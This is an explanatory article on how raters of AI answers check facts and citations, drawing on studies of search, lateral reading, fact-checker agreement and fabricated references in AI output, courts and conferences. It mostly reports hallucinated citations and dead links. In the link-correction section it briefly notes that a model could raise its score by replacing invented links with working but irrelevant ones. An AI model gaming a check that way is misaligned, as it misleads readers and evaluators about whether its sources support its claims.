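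People check somewhat more often in an experiment, though still seldom. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ten questions each and rate how much they trusted ChatGPT's replies. Replies came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some groups received relevant links, and others received links taken at random from other people's questions. Participants checked a citation in 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 replies with citations, and 42% of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. Moving the mouse over a citation displayed its web address, so someone recorded as checking a citation may not have read the page.

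Ding and colleagues found that even random citations raised participants' trust in a reply, though less than relevant ones did. A rater who behaved the same way could credit an answer for a citation that doesn't support it. Participants who checked a citation trusted the reply less. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to check what they already distrust, but finding an irrelevant link could also have lowered trust. If suspicion prompts checking, people are most likely to miss errors that seem plausible.

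None of these findings separates reluctance to check from other reasons for not checking. Ding and colleagues paid a flat $2 for a task that took about 17 minutes, so participants who checked citations earned less per hour. To measure reluctance alone, researchers would need to pay raters by the hour, give them ample time, tell them to search, and log what they do.

### When searching raises belief in false claims

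Getting people to search does not necessarily make them more accurate. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which people judged popular news articles. They treated the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers as the correct answer for each article. In all five, searching online made people more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

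| Experiment | What people did | Increase in false articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One group searched and another did not, within two days of publication | 5.7 percentage points |
| 2 | The same people judged an article before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, but three to six months after publication | 6.6 points |
| 4 | As in experiment 2, with articles about COVID-19 | 6.7 points |
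| 5 | One group had to search on Google, while a browser extension recorded the results | 10.7 points |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who at first correctly called an article false or misleading switched to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article switched the other way.

The likely cause is what Aslett and colleagues call a data void, a topic on which a search engine finds little reliable information but plenty from poor sources. Low-quality news sites often reuse each other's stories, so a search can return several pages that seem to confirm one another. In the fifth experiment, 38% of people who searched about a false article saw at least one unreliable news site in their results, compared with 15% for a true article.

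The wording of a query affected whether it returned unreliable sites. About 9% of queries were simply the article's headline or web address, and people with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Queries that included that phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while those with "famine" but not "engineered" never did.

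Raters of AI answers can make a similar mistake. Someone who pastes the false sentence "A tablespoon of honey has about 20 calories" into a search engine may find the recipe site that the AI system used and take it as independent confirmation. A more neutral query, such as "calories in a tablespoon of honey", leaves out the wrong number, so better sources may appear.

People whose search results included at least 10% unreliable sites believed false articles more often than people who did not search, while those who saw only very reliable sites believed them about as often as non-searchers. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the quality of people's results depended partly on what they typed.

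The gold labels are also imperfect. Agreement among the fact-checkers was only 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they retested.

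Searching can also make people find misleading content less credible. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos after watching them and again after searching online, and the average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The first average was already below the midpoint of the scale, so the searches may have confirmed doubts that people already had, while Aslett and colleagues' participants often started out believing the article or unsure about it.

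### Tasks that require evidence

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, measured how raters' judgments change when the task requires evidence. They collected 374 news articles, of which 368 were still online when the study's journalists rated them. Facebook's algorithms had flagged some as possibly needing a fact-check, and the rest were among the most popular of the day on mainstream and low-quality sites. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how misleading each article was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading).

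The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three versions of the task:

- **No research:** open the article and rate it.
- **Individual research:** first search for evidence for or against the article, then paste in the search terms and a link to the best evidence.
- **Collective research:** open up to four links that workers in the individual version had found, and choose the best. The selection included the most popular links among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

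In each version, 18 liberal, 18 moderate and 18 conservative workers rated every article. Four journalists also rated the articles, using the individual research form. The researchers calculated the correlation between the workers' ratings and a journalist's, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no relationship. The ratings of two journalists had an average correlation of 0.65.

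| | No research | Individual research | Collective research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per article | $0.50 | $1 | $1 |
| Correlation of one worker with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Workers needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Workers needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
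| Workers needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

Looking at evidence brought workers' ratings closer to the journalists' and narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives. The gap narrowed most on political articles from the Facebook set, where the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings rose from 0.69 to 0.81 with individual research and to 0.79 with collective research. The correlation hardly changed on the popular articles.

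A single worker did equally well with either kind of research, but larger groups did better when everyone searched separately. Resnick and colleagues explain this with a simple model:

rating = truth + group error + individual error.

Like majority voting, averaging cancels out individual errors but not errors the whole group shares. Workers who all read the same four links can all be misled by the same page, while workers who search separately are more likely to make different mistakes. About 16 workers who each did their own research, at a total of $16 per article, could match three journalists, but even 54 workers who did no research could not match two.

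Differences in who qualified and in pay could also account for part of the improvement. The individual research task was more complicated, and only 28% of the people assigned to it passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% for no research. The remaining workers may have been more careful to begin with. Selection is less likely to explain the gain from collective research, where 39% passed and a single worker improved just as much. But both research versions paid twice as much as the no-research version, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of seeing evidence from that of better pay.

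These results and the seemingly conflicting ones from Aslett and colleagues can both be true, because a correlation does not change if every rating moves by the same amount. If searching made workers rate every article one point less misleading, they would match the journalists' ranking just as well while accepting more false articles. In Aslett and colleagues' fifth experiment, searching raised the share of true articles rated true by 15 percentage points and the share of false articles rated true by 10.7. Developers who use raters to catch errors should therefore measure how many false claims the raters accept, in addition to their overall agreement with experts.

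That experiment also suggests that enforcing a search is not enough. Participants received full pay only if the researchers could verify that they had searched, and belief in false articles rose more than in the other four experiments. Raters also need to know how to choose a query and which results to trust.

Some studies of AI answers require raters to record evidence. Niwa and colleagues' raters had to give the web address and quote the passage behind their verdict, which lets someone else check it. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), three people with full internet access judged each atomic fact and agreed at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77. This is much higher than the 0.42 among Aslett and colleagues' professional fact-checkers, probably in part because a single fact is easier to judge than a whole news article. Neither study of AI answers compared its raters with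 others who did not look for evidence, so the benefit of searching in this kind of task is still unmeasured.

Researchers have proposed other designs without testing them. Wack and colleagues suggest giving volunteers more credit for rating notes on difficult claims and sending plausible claims that attract few ratings to professional fact-checkers. Resnick and colleagues suspect that combining their two research tasks would work best, so that raters search for themselves and also consider links from people with different politics. Raters should probably do their own search first, since reading the shared links beforehand could lead them all towards the same mistake.

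## How professional fact-checkers search

Raters could borrow two procedures from professional fact-checkers, who routinely choose queries and decide which results to trust. Lateral reading is a quick way to find out whether a source deserves trust. Line-by-line checking, which magazines use, traces every statement in a text to its origin.

### Leaving the page

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 45 people judge live websites while thinking aloud. Ten were fact-checkers at news and political fact-checking organisations, ten were historians with PhDs, and 25 were first-year students at Stanford University. They could click on links, open new tabs and search the web as they normally would. The three main tasks were:

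- **Bullying:** compare articles on two websites, with up to five minutes for each. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members.
- **Minimum wage:** judge an article on minimumwage.com in five minutes. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both.
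- **Court case:** find out in five minutes who paid the legal fees of nine students who had sued California over teacher tenure. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Score for judging the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
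| Score for judging minimumwage.com (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Score for the court case (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to find Welch's name | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

Most historians and students read down the page, which Wineburg and McGrew call vertical reading. They judged the College by its name, logo, layout and .org address, and nine students and two historians never left its first page. 60% of the students chose the College as the more reliable site, and five historians would not choose between the two sites. Seven historians commented on the article's reference list, and several gave it as a reason for trust. Four of its ten references led to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and an advocacy group, not to journal articles.

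The fact-checkers left almost at once. On minimumwage.com, one of them worked like this:

1. She looked at the article for six seconds and opened the "About" page, which named the Employment Policies Institute.
2. She opened the institute's own site in a new tab, found its description of itself useless, and searched for its name.
3. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry on the reference site SourceWatch, which called the institute a front group for a public relations firm.
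4. She followed the entry's citation to a National Public Radio story and searched within it for the institute's name. The story included a reporter's account of visiting the address and seeing no sign of an institute office.
5. Only then, a little over two minutes after starting, did she go back to the original article.

This is called lateral reading because the reader moves across browser tabs. It also depends on choosing results carefully. In the court case, the students found Welch's name fastest, but often on a partisan site. One fact-checker spent nearly 20 seconds reading the list of results before clicking. She skipped sites run by campaigners on both sides, found the name in Wikipedia and confirmed it in the Washington Post.

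The study is small, and two of its three tasks required finding out who was behind a website, which lateral reading is well suited to. The fact-checkers also knew more about news outlets and how search engines rank pages, so leaving the page early was probably only part of their advantage. Two of the historians read laterally too, and both quickly recognised the College's ideological agenda.

### Checking a text line by line

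Lateral reading can show that a source is trustworthy without confirming any particular statement in it. Magazine checkers have to confirm the statements. Practice varies, but a checker typically receives a finished draft, along with the writer's notes, recordings and documents, and works through four steps:

1. Mark every statement that could be wrong, including names, dates, numbers, quotations and descriptions such as "the largest".
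2. Trace each one to a primary source, the record closest to the event. This means the court judgment instead of a news report about it, or the study instead of the press release.
3. Contact the people whom the text describes or quotes, and outside experts where no document settles the point.
4. Note beside each statement what confirmed it, and send the failures back for correction.

Suppose a draft says that Ana Ruiz opened her bakery in 1987 and sells 400 loaves a day. The checker can confirm the year in a business register and the spelling of the name with Ruiz herself. She is a weaker source for the sales figure, because she has a reason to exaggerate it. The checker might ask for sales records, or have the writer change the sentence to "Ruiz says she sells 400 loaves a day". A rater usually cannot rewrite an AI answer, so they have to record the same doubt in their verdict.

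Fact-checking organisations usually start from a single public statement. *Crowdsourced Fact-checking* (La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps: choose a statement that matters to many people, gather evidence for and against it, judge it, discuss it until the assessors agree, and publish the verdict. Rating projects often replace the discussion with a majority vote, so a rater who has found the decisive document may never get to show it to the others.

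PolitiFact, an American organisation that checks politicians' statements, gives each statement one of six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and links to its evidence. La Barbera and colleagues found that some of the links no longer worked, especially on older statements. Raters should therefore save the relevant passage along with the web address, so that a later reviewer can inspect it in case the link stops working.

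The rule about primary sources can mislead someone who applies it too early. One of Wineburg and McGrew's historians began researching the court case by spending nearly three minutes on the legal filing, which never mentioned Welch. Finding a candidate answer in a secondary source, such as an encyclopedia, and then confirming it in a better one is usually quicker.

### Trials that taught lateral reading

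Several trials have tested whether students can learn the method. About 500 high school students took part in one trial, according to Stanford's own account, *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022). The researchers randomly assigned three of the six schools to use the new materials, according to Education Week (2020), and students there had six 50-minute lessons. By the end of the semester, these students had doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, but still earned only half of the possible points.

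That means the students started with about a quarter of the points, so a doubling sounds more impressive than it is. The doubling also includes any improvement they would have made without the lessons, because it only compares scores before and after. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* does report significant growth in the classes that received the lessons, in an analysis that accounted for the assignment of whole groups. But with only six schools, a difference between schools could look like an effect of the lessons. The final test came at the end of the semester, too early to show whether the skill lasted.

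CTRL-F, a Canadian programme for middle and high schools, teaches students to read laterally. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,278 students who took the course. According to CTRL-F's *The Evidence*, students read laterally 11% of the time before the course and 59% afterwards. The share of their answers that mentioned meaningful context, such as who was behind a claim, rose from 9% to 50%. CTRL-F also says that students still had these skills when they were tested again six weeks later.

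Only 994 of the students took that later test, and only 316 were in classes that the researchers matched with a control group taught by the same teacher. The rise from 11% to 59% is probably too large to come from practice with the test alone. But six weeks is short compared with the months some raters spend in the job.

Asking people whether they read laterally is a poor way to find out. In *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, 136 students in a civics course learned lateral reading and 94 took the ordinary course. Before the course, both groups said they used lateral reading strategies between "sometimes" and "often". On a five-point scale, the average rose from 3.36 to 3.54 among the students who learned the method and from 3.22 to 3.28 among the others. The biggest change was in how often students said they found out who publishes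 a website, which rose by 0.52 points in the first group and 0.21 in the second. A company that wants to know whether its raters check sources should look at what they open, since most will probably say that they do.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers disagree a good deal, though researchers often treat their verdicts as gold labels. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, hired three experienced fact-checkers to research 207 news articles. Facebook had selected the articles automatically, favouring those that were widely shared or that its models predicted to be misleading. The fact-checkers scored each article on several accuracy-related scales and marked it true, misleading, false or "can't tell".

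All three fact-checkers chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on another 42.0%, and all three chose different categories for 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38, close to the 0.42 among the fact-checkers in Aslett and colleagues' search experiments. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy scores was 0.62. It was lower for political articles (0.56) than for others (0.69).

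The three fact-checkers' disagreements do not seem to come from carelessness. Allen and colleagues had them discuss their differences on a trial set of 20 articles and found that the disagreements were reasoned. Four professional journalists who rated the same 207 articles agreed with each other about as much, with an average correlation of 0.67. Part of the trouble is that the raters judged whole articles, and an article can be accurate in every detail and still mislead.

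The same study compared the fact-checkers with 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers, who did no research and saw only each article's headline and opening lines. Each worker rated 20 articles, spending about 36 seconds on each. When the workers also saw the publisher's name, the average rating from eight workers, balanced by political party, correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. This was not significantly different from the correlation of 0.62 between fact-checkers. Without the publisher's name, it took 12 workers to get that close.

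With 22 workers who saw the publisher's name, the crowd's correlation with the average of three fact-checkers rose to 0.66. Comparing this directly with the 0.62 correlation between individual fact-checkers overstates the crowd's performance, because the average of three fact-checkers is steadier than any one of them. If the three agree with each other about equally, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, slightly below 0.62.

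Crowds do worse where professionals disagree. When Allen and colleagues used the ratings of 26 workers to sort articles into true and not true, the crowd matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict on 82.6% of the articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74.2% of those where they disagreed. Individual workers often got headlines wrong even when the crowd did well.

Other researchers had found crowds much less accurate, so La Barbera and colleagues tested whether better conditions would help. They took 120 statements that PolitiFact had checked in 2022, 20 for each of its six verdicts, and recruited 200 American workers through Prolific. Ten workers rated each statement, and each of them read it, searched for evidence and selected a web page before giving a rating.

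| | Two earlier studies | La Barbera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reducing the verdicts to true or false | 57.1% and 58.0% | 81.7% |
| Agreement of the crowd's average with PolitiFact (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.20 and 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among the workers themselves (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.09 and 0.04 | 0.22 |

The improvement is large, but its cause is unclear because La Barbera and colleagues changed the recruitment platform, simplified the task, raised the pay and used newer statements at the same time. They suspect that the quality of the workers mattered most, but did not test this separately. Of the 273 people who started, 55 gave up and 18 failed quality checks, which left a more persistent group.

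The last row matters most for AI evaluation. The workers often disagreed with each other, but the average of ten workers was accurate because many of their errors cancelled out. Agreement with PolitiFact kept rising until there were about eight to ten workers per statement. Projects that label AI answers often collect three or fewer verdicts per claim, so they cannot count on the same accuracy.

### What carries over to an AI answer

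Investigating a website's publisher is efficient because one finding applies to many pages. In the bullying task, one fact-checker needed less than two minutes to judge the College's article, and his conclusion also applied to the rest of its site. Raters can't judge an AI answer this way because it has no author or outlet whose record would show whether it is reliable. A rater who knows which company built the system still knows little about whether a given sentence is right. One answer may draw on a medical journal for its first sentence and a shop's blog for its second, so finding that the first source is good doesn't justify trusting the second.

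Raters therefore have to apply lateral reading to each source the answer cites, rather than to the answer as a whole. Where a sentence has no citation, the rater can search for the claim in neutral words. The caution against trusting appearances still applies to the whole answer. The tidy layout and references of the College's article impressed historians, and AI answers often have both. Ding and colleagues found that even random citations raise trust, which suggests that ordinary users make the same mistake.

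Editorial checking applies more directly to AI answers because it already treats a text as a list of separate statements. But a magazine checker has the writer's notes and can ask how the writer learned something. A rater who asks an AI system where a claim came from has to check the reply too.

Niwa and colleagues' 2026 study of AI answers used parts of both procedures. Raters worked from a list of vetted websites, so they didn't have to investigate publishers, and the passages they had to quote served the same purpose as a magazine checker's notes. But a rater can't confirm a true claim if the evidence is on a site outside the list. Subject experts need these steps too. Huang and colleagues' specialists misjudged many planted claims in their own fields, and most of Wineburg and McGrew's historians did badly although they evaluate documents for a living.

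Time is the main limit on how much a rater can check. Fact-checkers took an average of two minutes and eight seconds to find Welch's name, a single fact, while Min and colleagues paid raters for less than half a minute per fact. Some facts can be checked on the same page, which saves time, so a rater should first check the claims that could do the most harm and then the sources that several sentences depend on.

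### One cited sentence

Suppose an AI system answers a question about wages with this sentence: "According to the independent Employment Policies Institute, Danish-style minimum wages would raise food prices and reduce job opportunities in the United States." The citation links to the minimumwage.com article that Wineburg and McGrew used.

The rater first marks the four checkable claims in the sentence: that the institute holds this view, that the institute is independent, that food prices would rise, and that job opportunities would decrease. Next, the rater opens the article just long enough to see that it makes the argument and that the site is a project of the institute.

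Then the rater leaves the site and searches for the institute's full name in quotation marks and a word such as "funding". One historian who typed the website's name as separate words, without quotation marks, got a whole page of results from the organisation she was investigating. A better query leads to news reports about Berman and Company.

Knowing who is behind the institute settles whether it is independent, but not whether prices would rise. A lobbying firm can be right about economics. For the last two claims, the rater needs research by people with no stake in restaurants or hotels, and may find that economists disagree. Before that search, the record might look like this:

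| Claim | Verdict so far | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The institute holds this view | Supported | The article, on a site that the institute runs |
| The institute is independent | Refuted | News reports that a public relations firm for the restaurant and hotel industries created it |
| Food prices would rise | Undecided | Only the institute's article so far |
| There would be fewer job opportunities | Undecided | Only the institute's article so far |

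The rater adds each source's address, relevant passage and date. If the form allows only one verdict for the whole sentence, "inaccurate" is the right choice even before the economic research is complete, because "independent" is false and gives readers a reason to believe the rest.

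## Whether the cited source exists

In the minimum-wage example, the rater could open the cited article and find out who was behind it. Other citations in AI answers lead to an error page, an unrelated work or nothing. A rater needs to know which of these has happened before judging whether the source supports the sentence.

### Four ways a citation can fail

| Failure | Check that exposes it | Rough time | Can software do it? |
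|---|---|---|---|
| The work never existed | Search for the exact title, then look in the publisher's own records | A few minutes | Partly, but a person should confirm what it flags |
| A real work has the wrong authors, date or link | Compare each detail with the work itself | One or two minutes | Mostly, if a database has the correct record |
| The link once worked and is now dead | Open it, then look it up in a web archive | About a minute | Mostly, unless the site blocks software or the archive has no copy |
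| The source is real but unsupportive | Read the relevant passage | From a minute to an hour | Partly, if the software can read the source |

The times are estimates, and one judge thought the check could be even quicker. According to *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein wrote that a manual check would have "instantly" exposed a New York lawyer's fabricated citations. That is plausible for court cases, which have standard reference numbers. It takes longer to show that an obscure report does not exist, because a failed search may only mean that the rater looked in the wrong place.

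Courts and researchers disagree about when a faulty reference counts as fabricated. Gorenstein did not count real cases cited with a wrong name or page number. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined papers from three leading conferences on language technology. They counted a reference as fabricated if they found no matching work, or if it resembled a real work but had at least two key details wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, counted a reference that had a real title and the correct venue but listed entirely wrong authors. Sakai and colleagues might not have counted a reference for wrong authors alone, so counts from different studies are not directly comparable.

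A single reference can also fail in several ways. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. Sixty-six were wholly invented, and 27 mixed real and false details. About a third included an identifier that led to a real but different paper, so a reader who only clicked on the link would have seen nothing wrong. Ansari also reports that every reference failed in more than one way, but the method guaranteed this result by giving each one a main and a secondary category.

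### The check, step by step

1. Open the link or the DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers give to articles.
2. Compare the title, authors, publication and year with what appears on the page.
3. If the link fails or leads to a different work, search for the exact title in quotation marks. Then look for the work in the journal's table of contents or on the publisher's site.
4. Look up a dead address in a web archive such as the Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, and read the copy if there is one.
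5. Record whether the source exists, exists with wrong details, has gone offline, could not be found or could not be opened.

Suppose the honey answer's invented article on antibiotics comes with a DOI that opens a real paper on knee surgery. That paper's title and authors don't match the citation, and the cited journal's table of contents for the cited year doesn't list the article, so the rater records "not found".

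The publisher's records matter because search indexes contain errors too. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a 2024 conference paper that does not exist, and other papers had already cited it. In another case, a wrong identifier had spread to hundreds of later citations. An author can therefore pass on a bad reference without using AI.

Software can reduce the number of references that people need to check. Sakai and colleagues extracted about 740,000 references from 17,842 papers, selected those that appeared to cite work in their field, and compared the titles with several databases. They measured the similarity between two titles, s₁ and s₂, as

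similarity = 1 − d / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one title into the other, and |s₁| and |s₂| are the titles' lengths in characters. If no title in the databases scored at least 0.9, the software flagged the reference. A 100-character title could therefore contain ten wrong characters and still pass.

The software flagged references in 2,950 papers, but the researchers confirmed a fabrication in only 295 of them, so a flagged reference is worth checking but shouldn't be rejected on the flag alone. Many of the other flags came from misread text or the limits of simple title matching. Of the papers with one flagged reference, 5% contained a fabrication, compared with 61% of those with four.

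### Dead and invented links in current systems

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested whether the links in AI answers work, using two sets of questions. The first, DRBench, has 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The researchers analysed 23,269 links from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight were language models with web search, and two were deep research agents, which search many times and write long reports.

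Their software requested each address and counted it as broken if the site returned an error or did not respond. It made an exception for the error code 403, which often means that a site blocks automated visitors. It then looked up each broken link in the Wayback Machine. If the archive had a copy from any date, the researchers classified the link as stale, meaning that the page had once existed. If it had none, they classified the link as invented:

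invented links = broken links − stale links.

| System | Links | Broken | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
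| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary models do (10.7% of links compared with 4.8%). But Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the average for the ordinary models. The difference therefore reflects Gemini's agent more than deep research in general. Gemini's agent produced an average of 113 links per question, so a rater would find about 15 invented ones in a typical report.

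The division between stale and invented links is only approximate, because a real page that the Wayback Machine never copied would count as invented. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because they left out blocked pages and other uncertain cases, but they acknowledge that gaps in the archive can inflate them. A rater who finds no archived copy should record that there is no evidence the page existed, which is a weaker claim than saying the AI system made it up.

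The second set of questions, ExpertQA, covers 32 academic and professional fields. Three newer models produced 168,021 links, of which 8.2% were broken. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, the combined rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, but 17.4% of Claude's links in medicine were broken. The links came from the search data each company's system returned, which may include pages the written answer did not cite.

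### Letting the model correct its links

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, a small program that a language model can use to check links while it writes an answer. The program classifies a link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. The model can then replace bad links and check again. The researchers tried this on 435 of the ExpertQA questions.

| Model | Broken links before | Broken links after |
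|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The method depends on the model acting on the results. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work. The program also could not classify 10% to 20% of the links that the three larger models proposed, mostly because sites blocked it. The researchers used a real browser to open 600 unclassified links from an earlier run, and 89% led to live pages or to working sites that restricted access. Human raters are useful for these links because they can often open pages that block software.

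The experiment did not test whether the replacement links supported the claims. A model could improve its score without helping the reader by replacing an invented link with a working link to an irrelevant page.

### A true claim and a missing page

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested four deep research agents on investment reports about large American companies. One report stated that Synopsys was buying Ansys, another software company, for about $35 billion. Other sources confirmed this, but the cited press-release link returned an error and the Wayback Machine had no copy.

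Another report stated that the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. It cited the authority's real page on the case, which gives 3 November as the closing date. An existence check would pass this citation and reject the Synopsys one, even though the Synopsys claim is true.

Haque and colleagues estimate that readers could not verify 10% to 20% of the claims from their citations, but in their detailed results this holds only for the better agents. Across two report formats, the share of unverified claims was 14% to 17% for OpenAI's agent, 19% to 24% for Perplexity's, 30% to 55% for Gemini's and 47% to 59% for Grok's. Language models made these judgments, so some may be wrong.

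### From ChatGPT's bibliographies to search

Early versions of ChatGPT wrote references from memory and often invented them. Rao and colleagues recount a 2023 test by Alkaissi and McFarlane in which ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic. None of the titles existed, and the database numbers belonged to unrelated papers. Later that year, Walters and Wilder asked for bibliographies on 42 topics and found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Many of the real references also had errors, such as a wrong volume or page number. A link did not indicate that a reference was real, since 18% of the fabricated references had one, compared with 5% of the real ones.

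Web search gave models real pages to cite. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported that 40% to 70% of medical links from models without web access were valid, while models with search avoided invented links. However, Rao and colleagues found invented links at rates of 3% to 13%, so search does not always prevent them.

The fall from 55% to between 3% and 13% probably overstates the improvement, because the two figures measure different things. Walters and Wilder checked whether the cited works existed, while Rao and colleagues checked only web addresses. A made-up title with a working link to an unrelated paper would pass Rao and colleagues' check, even though the cited work doesn't exist.

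Newer models still invent references when they write from memory. Rao and colleagues cite GhostCite, a 2026 study of 13 models, which found fabrication rates from 14% to 95%. This suggests that search accounts for much of the improvement, although the tests used different models and questions. Systems released since these studies may have different rates.

### Fabrications in court filings

Lawyers have submitted invented cases to courts since at least 2023, when a court sanctioned a New York attorney in *Mata v. Avianca* over citations from ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database of such filings, which also includes false quotations and outdated advice. It contained 1,600 examples from 35 countries, 1,116 of them from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The total doesn't measure how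 common the problem is, because the public contributes cases and many filings go unchecked.

In some cases, a colleague's review failed to catch the error. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois brief that cited a nonexistent case. The lawyer who drafted it had used ChatGPT and expected other partners to review her work. They did, but the lead lawyer said he did not see checking cases as part of his final review. In December 2025, the court fined the firm $50,000 and the individual lawyer $10,000.

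Late drafts make checking harder. In a Delaware case that Keckley (2026) reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a local lawyer said he had received a brief with AI-generated authorities at the last minute. The judge found that this lawyer and two others had broken professional rules, but fined only the other two.

Other lawyers relied on AI to check AI-generated text. In a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist, according to The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. On 5 February 2026, Judge Failla entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a trial. In a Louisiana case, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude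 to fix them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations.

### Fabrications in conference papers

Academic reviewers have missed invented references too. Sakai and colleagues studied six conferences and found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At the last of the six conferences, 3.7% of papers had them. These figures are probably underestimates, because the software checked only some references and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers. At the field's SIGCSE conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

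Ansari's 100 references came from 53 NeurIPS papers, each of which had three to five expert reviewers. One reference listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found the references and had people verify them, so an independent recount would be useful.

These cases show that fabricated references get through review, but not how well people detect them when they try. Reviewers mainly judge the research, and many never look up the references. In a survey that Rao and colleagues cite, 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. A rater told to check whether references exist could do much better.

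### Whether search makes bad citations harder to catch

Search may replace fabricated references with real ones that don't support the claim, which people may find harder to catch. Haque and colleagues provide suggestive evidence for this replacement. They separated claims that were missing from the cited source from claims whose links were too general, changeable or inaccessible to check. Missing claims were more common in seven of eight comparisons; the exception was Gemini's agent in one report format. But they did not run the same systems without search, so their results cannot establish that one kind of failure replaced the other.

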